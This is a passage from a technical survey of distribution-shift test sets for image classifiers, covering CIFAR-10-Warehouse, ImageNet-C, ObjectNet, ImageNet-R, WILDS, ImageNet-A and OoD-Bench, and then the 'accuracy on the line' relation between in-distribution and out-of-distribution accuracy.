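The change of search terms matters because nothing now controls the mix of object types within each class. A search for "airplane" returns the engine's top-ranked images for that word, which are probably mostly airliners. The colour filter then changes the mix again, because trucks are often red but deer rarely are. So the types of object within each class change along with the source, the decade and the style of picture.

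The class definitions may also have changed. Krizhevsky specifies that "truck" in CIFAR-10 covers only big trucks and that pickups belong to neither "truck" nor "automobile". An image search for "truck" does not apply this rule, and Sun and colleagues do not say whether they removed pickups when cleaning the results. If pickups remain in the "truck" class, a model trained on CIFAR-10 must choose between two classes that both exclude them, and it is marked wrong whenever it picks "automobile".

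The cartoons differ more clearly from the original CIFAR-10 images. The class names still apply to them, so the test is fair in that sense. But it measures whether a model can extend a class to pictures that were deliberately left out of its training set, which is a different task from recognising new photographs.

To test the effect of class imbalance, Sun and colleagues built a nearly balanced version of the collection, with up to 100 images per class from each set. A network trained in the ordinary way on four extra sets, collected for training, averaged 87.5% on this version and 87.9% on the full collection. Uneven class sizes therefore had little effect on that average, though they could matter more for a single set. The team also recorded the wrongly labelled pictures they found during cleaning, and they suggest that the collection could help researchers who study noisy labels. They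 do not estimate how many errors remain, so it is hard to say how much of a drop in accuracy comes from wrong labels.

### Is a colour filter a domain?

Sun and colleagues treat each of the 180 sets as a domain. This fits the usual definition, under which a domain is any group of examples that someone treats as coming from one distribution. The groups don't have to differ by any minimum amount or have separate causes.

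Suppose a search engine's results for class y follow a distribution P(x | y), and each picture falls under one main colour c. Then

P(x | y) = Σ_c w_c P(x | y, c),

where w_c is the share of that class's pictures with colour c. A colour filter picks out one term of this sum. The 12 colour sets from Google are thus 12 slices of one source, at least if the filter does nothing except filter. In practice the engine may also go deeper into its results to find enough purple frogs, so the slices can include pictures that an unfiltered search would never have shown.

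How easily a network can tell two sets apart is a poor guide to whether their difference matters for accuracy. A network could probably separate a red set from a blue one almost perfectly from their average colour. But networks could hardly tell CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10, and classifiers still did worse on CIFAR-10.1.

A domain's usefulness depends on the claim it is meant to support. Colour sets are a reasonable test of whether a model relies on colour, for example by calling any mostly blue picture a ship or an airplane. They are much weaker evidence about new environments, since no model will be used where all ten classes are yellow. The years in CIFAR-10-F are more like real environments, because cameras and car designs change over time and a model in use will be given photographs taken after it was trained.

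The choice of search site is also a plausible source of shift. *Assessing Model Robustness in Complex Visual Environments* (Sun, 2024) cites earlier work by Torralba and Efros that lists different websites among the causes of selection bias. The accuracies in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* are consistent with this. The network trained on the four extra sets scored 96% on the Pexels sets and 83% on the photographs from Baidu, although the team searched both sites with the same class names and with colour filters. Adding "cartoon" to the search lowered the network's accuracy by about 5 points on Google and 18 on Bing. These figures are averages over the colours, so they don't show how much colour matters.

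### 180 sets and far fewer environments

The number of domains matters because researchers want to generalise from them. Suppose someone measures how much better method A does than method B on each set and takes the average as an estimate for environments in general. If the n results are independent, the uncertainty of the average shrinks as n grows. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the n sets are worth only

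n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 180 and ρ = 0.1, that is fewer than 10. Even with ρ = 0.01, it is about 65.

Nobody has published the value of ρ for CIFAR-10-W, and it would differ between comparisons, but it is probably above zero. The 180 sets come from only eight sources and use the same ten class names. The cartoon sets share a style, and Baidu, 360 and Sogou offer identical colour options. The same picture may also appear in more than one set, because Google can return photographs hosted on Flickr, and a red and yellow parrot could pass both colour filters. When Sun and colleagues plotted features of the bird pictures in two dimensions, the red and yellow groups partly overlapped. The overlap doesn't show that any pictures are duplicates, but the team describes no search for duplicates. Duplicates in different sets would make the sets agree more often than independent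 ones, so the average accuracy would look more certain than it is, though it would not necessarily be higher or lower.

Sun and colleagues argue that the sets differ in a way that matters. They compared how pairs of groups rank methods and found correlations of 0.31 between ordinary and unusual generated pictures, 0.44 between Google and Flickr, and 0.65 between cartoons from Bing and Baidu. They see no obvious correlation in these figures, but that description fits 0.65 poorly, and the two cartoon groups share a style. Each figure comes from ranking only about ten methods, however, so none is precise. Sun and colleagues also observe that rankings become stable when results are averaged over many diverse sets. This is to be expected, but a ranking can also become stable because the same few sources recur.

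The overall average also depends on how many colours each website offers. Every set counts equally, so Pexels makes up 11% of the score with its 20 colours, while Sogou makes up 7% with its 12. For the network above, counting each combination of source and style once would lower the average from 87.85% to 87.35%. This change is small compared with the differences between sources, but it could reverse the order of two methods with similar scores.

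A careful analysis would therefore group the sets by source and style before calculating any margin of error. It could also leave out one source at a time to check whether the conclusion still holds, which is easy with CIFAR-10-W because its folders keep the sources separate. CIFAR-10-W still has many more real sources and styles than a benchmark with four domains.

### Do generated images count as natural shift?

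The searched sets, including the cartoons, fit the definition of natural shift fairly well because people made the pictures and put them online for their own reasons. The generated sets are harder to classify. Stable Diffusion makes each picture from a prompt instead of altering an existing picture, so these sets aren't synthetic shift in the usual sense and would pass Taori and colleagues' test for natural shift.

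Generated sets are best reported as a third kind of test set. Each picture's label comes from the prompt, so it is wrong whenever the generator draws something else, and the pictures reflect the generator's training data and tendencies. Sun and colleagues found generated pictures comparatively easy to classify and suggest this is because the objects are large and distinct. If they are easier, averaging them with the searched sets makes a model look better than it would on web pictures alone. Generated sets are still relevant to a system that will have to classify generated pictures, which are now common online.

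How unfamiliar the generated sets are depends on the model's training data. Two of the four extra training sets came from the same generator as these sets, so for a network trained on those two, the 12 generated colour-photograph sets differ from familiar data by little more than a colour word in the prompt. Both the source and the decade of the images are new to a network trained on CIFAR-10.

### Repeating the searches

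A later team that followed the same procedure could not expect to get the same pictures, because search engines change their indexes and rankings, and results can depend on the user's location. Sun and colleagues name the sites and describe the colour options, but they don't give the search dates or written rules for the cleaning. According to the release notes by sxzrt (2024), the account that hosts the dataset, the pictures are stored in class folders under serial numbers such as 0001.jpg, with no web addresses, so anyone tracing a picture to its page would have to search for the picture itself.

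The generated sets are easier to extend because the team published the prompts and the exact model version. Someone else could make thousands of new images by nearly the same process, though the manual cleaning would differ.

Few other researchers seem to have used CIFAR-10-W so far. The Australian National University's entry for *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* lists two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. The older sets remain in use. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), which estimates and ranks models' accuracy without using labels, tested 65 CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and a copy of the original test images with added noise.

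## Other ways to build a shifted test set

CIFAR-10-W changes the source of its images, and many other properties change along with it. Other test sets are built around a chosen cause of shift, such as fog, an unusual camera angle or a new hospital. The table sorts them by what changes and who controls the change.

| Design | What changes | Who or what controls it | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
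| Programmed corruption | The pixels of existing images | A program | ImageNet-C | 50,000 images in 75 versions each |
| Staged photographs | Room, rotation, viewpoint | Instructions to photographers | ObjectNet | 50,000 images |
| Changed depiction | The medium, such as paint or embroidery | Search terms | ImageNet-R | 30,000 images |
| Recorded metadata | Hospital, camera, region or year | Whoever splits the records | iWildCam | 203,029 images |
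| Filtering by failure | Difficulty for one model | That model's errors | ImageNet-A | 7,500 images |

### Programmed corruptions

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) simulated 15 kinds of image damage, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression. They applied each kind at five severities to ImageNet's validation images to make ImageNet-C, and did the same to the CIFAR-10 test images to make CIFAR-10-C. Every corrupted image is a copy of a clean one, so a drop in accuracy between the two sets can't come from one set having harder objects.

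Scores on CIFAR-10-C are comparable only if they are computed on the same corruptions and severities. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts 19 corruptions in the CIFAR version and 15 in ImageNet-C, which keeps the other four for validation. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses 15 corruptions at the highest severity only, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich combine all five levels. An early version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), found that results on 32 by 32 images, the size used in CIFAR-10-C, do not predict robustness on larger ones.

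For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates E over the five severities s of a corruption c and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, which is 100% for AlexNet and 76.7% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean images, so a relative version of the score subtracts each model's clean error from its error under corruption. Suppose a model's error rises from 24% to 62% under some corruption while AlexNet's rises from 44% to 80%. The original score is 62/80, or 78%, which looks like an improvement. The relative score is 38/36, or 106%, because the newer model's error rose slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found in their measured results that relative robustness had not improved from AlexNet to ResNet.

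A low score on corrupted images can mean that the model is fragile or that the corruption has removed the information needed to recognize the object. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) improves on this design. It tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, under 133 settings: 42 alterations at three severities each and seven on-or-off changes such as flipping. It also tests the models without the pictures, to show how much of the pictures' benefit an alteration removes, which the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 90.2% of the questions in a general test correctly with the pictures and 42.0% without them, a difference of 48.2 points. Its largest drop under any alteration was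 30.2 points, or 63% of that difference.

They also found that mild-looking damage can hurt a model's performance more than severe-looking damage. Light glass blur lowered the scores of nine models by 8.1 points on average, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. The relative measure is less reliable when pictures add little to a model's score. On a harder set of 532 questions, pictures raised one model's score by only 7.1 points, and its average relative loss was negative, probably because of noise. LAION-C, another recent benchmark, uses stranger corruptions meant for models trained on web data.

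### Staged photographs

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an available object from a short list. An app then randomly assigned a room, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and an animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object. For almost every class, the app showed no example pictures, so that workers would not look for one particular style of object. 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the team kept 50,000 in 313 classes. Many of the rejected images were photographs of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object.

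ObjectNet has 18,574 images in the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). ImageNet classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these images than on the same classes in ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right, while seven people scored around 95% in a preliminary test on ObjectNet.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the fall in accuracy to the three controls. They report gaps between the best and worst settings of about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. But they ranked the settings within each class before averaging over classes, which produces a gap even if the settings make no difference. Each class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. With so few images and 29% accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points between the best and worst of four equally easy rooms.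 The true effect of the room is therefore probably well below 15 points.

Clutter may also lower scores on ObjectNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the classifiers should have received only the part of each image showing the labelled object, not whole scenes containing several objects. With whole scenes, a classifier that names the table under a labelled teapot is marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues describe most objects as centred and rarely hidden, so the two accounts differ on how much clutter matters. A low ObjectNet score is good evidence that a classifier has trouble with ordinary household photographs, but weaker evidence that rotation or background is the cause.

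### Changed depiction

ImageNet's annotators were instructed to collect photographs, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of the kinds of images those instructions excluded. The team searched mainly on Flickr for images of 200 ImageNet classes, using words such as "origami", "tattoos" and "embroidery". Crowd workers and then graduate students filtered the results. The team also added the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an earlier test set, after removing mirrored duplicates, black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class.

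A ResNet-50's error rate was 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R. Basart and colleagues connect such failures to a reliance on natural texture. An embroidered dog, for example, has the outline of a dog but the surface of cloth. But shape often changes too. A plush dog has different proportions from a living one, and cartoonists exaggerate features, so a low score can't be attributed to texture alone.

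PACS and DomainNet group pictures by style, so that researchers can train models on some styles and test them on another. PACS has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers usually hold out each domain in turn and average the four scores. A poor average can result from one very hard style and three easy ones, so the separate scores are more informative.

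### Splits along recorded metadata

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets from data that specialists had collected for their own fields. Each example has a domain label, such as the hospital it came from. In domain generalisation, no domain appears in both the training and test sets. In subpopulation shift, only the proportions of the domains differ between the two sets, and the score is usually the accuracy on the worst domain.

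The table gives the training and OOD test splits of three WILDS datasets, as listed in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023).

| Dataset | Task | Training images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify the animal in a camera-trap photo | 129,809 from 243 cameras | 42,791 from 48 others |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in a tissue image | 302,436 from 3 hospitals | 85,054 from 1 other |
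| FMoW | Classify land use in a satellite image | 76,863 from 11 years | 22,108 from 2 later years |

FMoW combines both kinds of shift, because its test images come from new years but the same five world regions. The score is accuracy on the worst region. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model is right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so it scores 32.8%. They list 523,846 images, but the version in common use is much smaller, and *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) lists 141,696.

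A low score on new cameras may mean that the model learned the backgrounds of the old ones, or that the new cameras take pictures that are harder to classify, for instance because animals pass farther away. Training a second model on photographs from the new cameras would help separate these explanations. The number of test domains also matters. Camelyon17 has 85,054 test images but only one test hospital, so it provides little evidence about hospitals in general, and results on it are erratic.

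Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift caused a substantial drop in performance. They left out several realistic candidates for this reason, including driving scenes from different locations and product reviews from different categories. Because WILDS contains only shifts already known to hurt ordinary models, it is useful for developing better methods, but it can't be used to estimate how often a change of place or time does harm.

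### Keeping the images that a model got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by collecting photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse and downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each picture, and the team deleted the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 pictures and chose clear images by hand. For dragonflies, the initial 81,413 pictures fell to 8,925 after the filter, 1,452 after the limit on confusions and 80 after the selection by hand.

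This procedure is biased against the filtering model and any model that makes similar mistakes. Suppose models A, B and C each misclassify 200 of 1,000 photographs, so all three have 80% accuracy. B is closely related to A and shares 160 of its errors, while C has a different design and shares 80. A researcher keeps only the 200 photographs that A got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Wrong on the 200 kept | Accuracy on the 200 kept |
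|---|---|---|---|
| A (the filter) | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| B (relative of A) | 80% | 160 | 20% |
| C (different design) | 80% | 80 | 60% |

C now seems far more robust than A, although they are equally accurate on the original pool. If the researcher had filtered with C, C would have scored 0% and A 60%.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a transformer, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better architectures are a promising route to robustness. Part of DeiT-base's lead may come from making different mistakes from the ResNet used to filter the images. But similarity to that ResNet cannot explain all the low scores, because AlexNet, a much older and quite different network, scored only 1.8%, and DeiT-tiny scored 7.3% with the same basic design as DeiT-base. The low scores show that many networks share weaknesses,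 since people can still recognise the objects, with an accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues estimate at about 90%.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) had the same problem because it used one network, EfficientNet, to pick half of its images for being hard. It therefore also compared people and networks on the other half alone. This check is useful but biased in the opposite direction, because EfficientNet had classified all of those images correctly. It is better to filter with several dissimilar models and also publish scores on the unfiltered pool.

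The bias can also arise in tabular data. Dimitriadis and colleagues selected test regions from 40 tabular datasets with a search algorithm that made the splits progressively harder for a set of learner models. Any later ranking on such splits depends partly on which models were in that set.

### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts shifts by their effect on the data rather than by how a designer produced them. It measures diversity shift, where the inputs are unfamiliar, and correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes.

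Let p be the training distribution and q the test distribution, and let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. Let S be the values of z that occur in only one of the two, and T the values that occur in both. Then

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Ye and colleagues assume that the label frequencies and the true labelling rule stay the same.

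Suppose that digits have two labels, and that half the digits are red and half green in both the training and test sets. In training, 90% of red digits have label 1 and 90% of green ones have label 0. In the test set, both figures are 10%. For each colour, the absolute differences between the training and test proportions of the two labels sum to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so D_cor = ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8, and D_div = 0. If every test digit were blue instead, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

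Nobody can list all such features in a photograph, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two measures in four steps:

1. They train a network to tell training examples from test examples, given the picture and its label. The network has to compress each picture into eight numbers.
2. They estimate how densely each dataset fills the space of those numbers.
3. They treat regions where either density is almost zero as S, and regions where both are clearly above zero as T.
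4. They approximate the two integrals by random sampling.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (hair colour linked to gender) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 |
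| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The estimates are most believable at the extremes, where they agree with how the datasets were built. Others are doubtful. The value for Camelyon17 exceeds the maximum of 1 and has a huge error. ImageNet-R consists of depictions that ImageNet's rules excluded, yet its diversity shift is close to zero. PACS has a similar change of style and scores 0.81. The high correlation shift for ImageNetV2 may also be unreliable, because the method estimates a separate density for each class and ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class.

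As Ye and colleagues point out, neither number measures difficulty. ImageNet-A is close to zero on both, yet a ResNet-50 gets almost all of it wrong. The distinction is still useful for choosing tests, because a method that trains a model to ignore a misleading colour may not help it classify sketches if it has never seen one.

### Control against realism

Controlling how test images are made lets researchers say why a model failed. The study of unusual poses tests models on the same 3D object upright and rotated, with no background, so only the rotation can explain a difference in accuracy. *OOWL500* (2021) argues for bringing data collection back to the laboratory for this reason, and uses drones to photograph objects from planned angles. Controlled sets can also cover cases that are rare online but matter in practice, such as an overturned chair.

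The argument for using realistic shifts is that a precise answer about the wrong shift has little value. Koh and colleagues chose their splits with specialists who had encountered these shifts in their own work. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Taori and colleagues similarly found that robustness to synthetic shifts often failed to carry over to natural ones.

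Good metadata can provide some of both. Basart and colleagues trained classifiers on 200,000 Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts, all taken in North America in 2019 with a new type of camera. Each of their OOD test sets had a real shift in one attribute and kept the others fixed. A ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on ID images, 28.6% with an older camera, 27.7% on pictures from 2017, 28.3% on pictures from 2018, and 56.7% in France. The comparison makes camera and year unlikely explanations for the French result. It can't separate the effects of building styles, shop signs and the mix of businesses, because the metadata recorded only the country.

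## When accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on the original test

Every model scored lower on the replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on the original tests, but the ranking hardly changed. Researchers have since found the same pattern on test sets that differ much more from the training data. The pattern, which they call accuracy on the line, is that OOD accuracy across many models is close to a linear function of ID accuracy once both are rescaled. Where it holds, a model's ID accuracy is enough to predict its OOD accuracy. It doesn't always hold, so a developer who chooses models by ID accuracy alone is assuming that it holds for the shift those models will face.

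### Why raw percentages will not do

In 2018, Recht and colleagues fitted a line to raw accuracy percentages for CIFAR-10.1: new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.51%. For a model with 40% accuracy on the old test, the line gives an impossible −0.7%. It fit well because all 30 models scored between 82% and 97.1% on the old test, a range short enough for a curve to look straight.

The usual remedy is the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.13 units, while going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.36. Accuracy on the line means that

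Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ u × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + v,

with the same slope u and offset v for every model in the group.

In the 2018 test, Shake-Shake with Cutout fell from 97.1% on the old images to 93.0% on the new ones, and cuda-convnet fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Shake-Shake's lead grew from 8.6 to 15.5 percentage points, but in probit units it hardly changed, from 0.70 to 0.72. The line through the two models' points on the probit scale has slope u = 1.04 and intercept v = −0.49. It predicts 86.0% for ResNet-110, which scored 85.2%, and 23% for a model with 40% on the old test.

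Miller and colleagues give a stricter definition, the *correlation property*. Two distributions and a family of models have this property if one such curve gives every model's OOD accuracy to within a tolerance α. They conjecture that a tolerance of one percentage point is enough for CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW, provided the models are trained by ERM on the ID training data alone.

### Ten lines from 3,000 models

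To find out how common the pattern is, Miller and colleagues trained many models on each ID dataset, varying the architecture, optimiser, amount of data and random seed. They tested every model on the ID and OOD data and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to transformers, and over 100,000 evaluations. In the table, R² is the share of the variance in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

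| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
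| iWildCam, after ImageNet pretraining | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Classical theory gave no reason to expect such tight fits. It bounds the accuracy gap by |acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′), where d measures the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is large, almost any OOD accuracy satisfies the bound. The measured accuracies differed greatly between the distributions, yet one could be predicted from the other.

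Most training choices only moved a model along the line. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied the models' size and regularisation, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on 1% to 80% of that data. The R² was 0.99 in every case. So a strong network stopped early loses about as much accuracy under the shift as a weaker network trained to the end, if the two have the same accuracy on the original test.

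Extra training data from another source can change the line, though it often doesn't. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the usual line, but those trained further on iWildCam followed a different one. Miller and colleagues also applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These networks lay on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new images but still below it. This suggests that accuracy falls on the replications partly because of training on CIFAR-10 and partly because the new images are harder.

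Language models show a related pattern. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. They found that the pretraining data determined this relationship, while model size and architecture generally had little effect.

### Where the line disappears

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with a single test hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance in this two-class task) to 95%. The scatter remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the scatter considerably but did not remove it.

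"Accuracy on the Line" suggests that similar images from the same slide or hospital may contribute to the scatter in Camelyon17 results, because a test set full of near-copies behaves like a much smaller one. In a CIFAR-10 simulation, OOD accuracy became more variable when the test set was filled with altered versions of a few images. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the Camelyon17 scatter it accounts for.

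Some artificial corruptions also break the pattern. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the R² was only 0.44, against 0.990 for fog.

The line is also not mathematically necessary for any dataset, since anyone can build a model that falls off it. Suppose a program flips a coin for each image to decide whether to use Shake-Shake's answer or guess at random among the ten classes. Its accuracy is about 54% on the old images and 52% on the new ones, where the line predicts about 35%. This classifier has no practical use, but it shows that the line describes the models people usually train, and a new kind of model may not follow it.

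### The easy-and-hard mixture

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose both test sets mix easy and hard images in different proportions. A classifier has error rate e on the easy images and κe on the hard ones, where κ is the same for all classifiers. The shares of easy and hard images are p₁ and p₂ in the old set, and q₁ and q₂ in the new one. Then

old error = (p₁ + κp₂) e

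new error = (q₁ + κq₂) e.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes e, the only quantity that differs between classifiers. The ratio of new to old error is therefore a constant, r = (q₁ + κq₂) / (p₁ + κp₂). In terms of accuracy,

new accuracy = r × old accuracy + (1 − r).

This is a straight line in raw percentages, and it passes through 100% on both tests. (The last step of the published derivation leaves out the constant 1 − r.) With κ = 9, if half of the old images and 90% of the new ones were hard, every model's error would rise from 5e to 8.2e, a factor of 1.64.

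Recht and colleagues' error rates for individual models contradict the constant ratio, although their fitted line looks consistent with it. Under that ratio, a slope of 1.62 implies an offset of −62%, and they estimated −65.51% with a margin of 3.16 points.

| Model | Old error | New error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 18.0% | 31.1% | 1.7 |
| cuda-convnet | 11.5% | 22.5% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
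| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 2.9% | 7.0% | 2.4 |
| DARC | 3.4% | 10.5% | 3.1 |

Sampling error can't explain the spread. Even if we take the ends of the 95% intervals that bring the two models closest together, AlexNet's ratio is at most 1.9 and DARC's is at least 2.4. If DARC had AlexNet's ratio, it would have misclassified about 6% of the new images instead of 10.5%.

The weak point is probably the assumption that κ is fixed. A better network has already learned most of the easy images, so its remaining errors are concentrated among the hard ones and its κ is larger. That would explain why the ratio tends to grow with accuracy, but if κ varies between models, the algebra no longer guarantees a line. Recht and colleagues presented the mixture as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

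### Skill, difficulty and random directions

In 2019, Recht and colleagues replaced the two groups of images with a continuous range of difficulty. Each image has a difficulty τ, and each model j has a skill s_j. The model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s_j − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over the images gives

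accuracy = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ leaves a linear function of skill. Two test sets give two linear functions of the same skill, so each is also a linear function of the other, with

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and the offset is negative, which is close to the line through Shake-Shake and cuda-convnet. The ratio of errors also rises with accuracy, as expected. That line predicts a ratio of 1.8 at AlexNet's accuracy and 2.4 at DARC's, so DARC still does worse than predicted.

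The account depends on roughly the same images being hard for all models. If one model relies on the background and another on the shape of the object, a single skill number can't describe both, and a shift in backgrounds will lower only the first model's accuracy.

Miller and colleagues derive a line in a different way, for two classes and linear classifiers. The examples of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the classes have opposite means, μ and −μ. The shift multiplies the means by α, moves them a distance β in a random direction and multiplies the spread σ by γ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, including the one a classifier uses to separate the classes. The random movement therefore has hardly any effect on accuracy, and

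Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

This line has no offset, so it can't by itself reproduce the one for CIFAR-10.1. It is mainly useful for identifying when the line should fail. That could happen if an adversary who knows the models chooses a direction that lowers the accuracy of some more than others, or if pretraining data contains information about the shift. The line also breaks if the noise changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size.

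Miller and colleagues tested the last of these predictions on images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, but ordinary Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good support for one part of a very simplified theory, but the theory still can't predict whether a new hospital will behave like CIFAR-10.2 or like Camelyon17.

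### Downward slopes

The line appeared much less often in a broader survey of datasets. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 ImageNet-pretrained networks and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy along a clear line. On others, networks with almost the same ID accuracy differed widely OOD, all the networks failed OOD, or the points showed no clear pattern. They found no pair on which OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy was still a good strategy.

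Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that such studies missed cases where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises because their models were too similar. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, although the ID range was narrow. They then trained thousands more last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a much wider range of ID accuracy and showed an obvious falling trend alongside a rising one.

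The effect was no longer visible when Teney and colleagues plotted the same data differently. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, which produced a vertical band like one of Wenzel and colleagues' patterns.

The most striking plots come from classifiers that the penalty deliberately made to differ from one another, which few people would train for use. But Teney and colleagues also tried well-known training methods on five other datasets, and found inverse patterns of varying strength on four. One of the four, a bird dataset called waterbirds, is designed to reverse the link between bird and background from training to test, so a trade-off there is unsurprising. A task that involves classifying research abstracts from a later period by subject provides stronger evidence, because nobody engineered the shift. On hospital readmissions,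 the relation was mostly positive. Teney and colleagues concede they can't estimate how common inverse patterns are.

### Curves under changing proportions

The relation can also bend. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied subpopulation shift, with 90% of training examples from a majority group and 10% from a minority, and an OOD test split evenly between them. If M and m are a model's accuracies on the two groups, then

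ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m and OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m.

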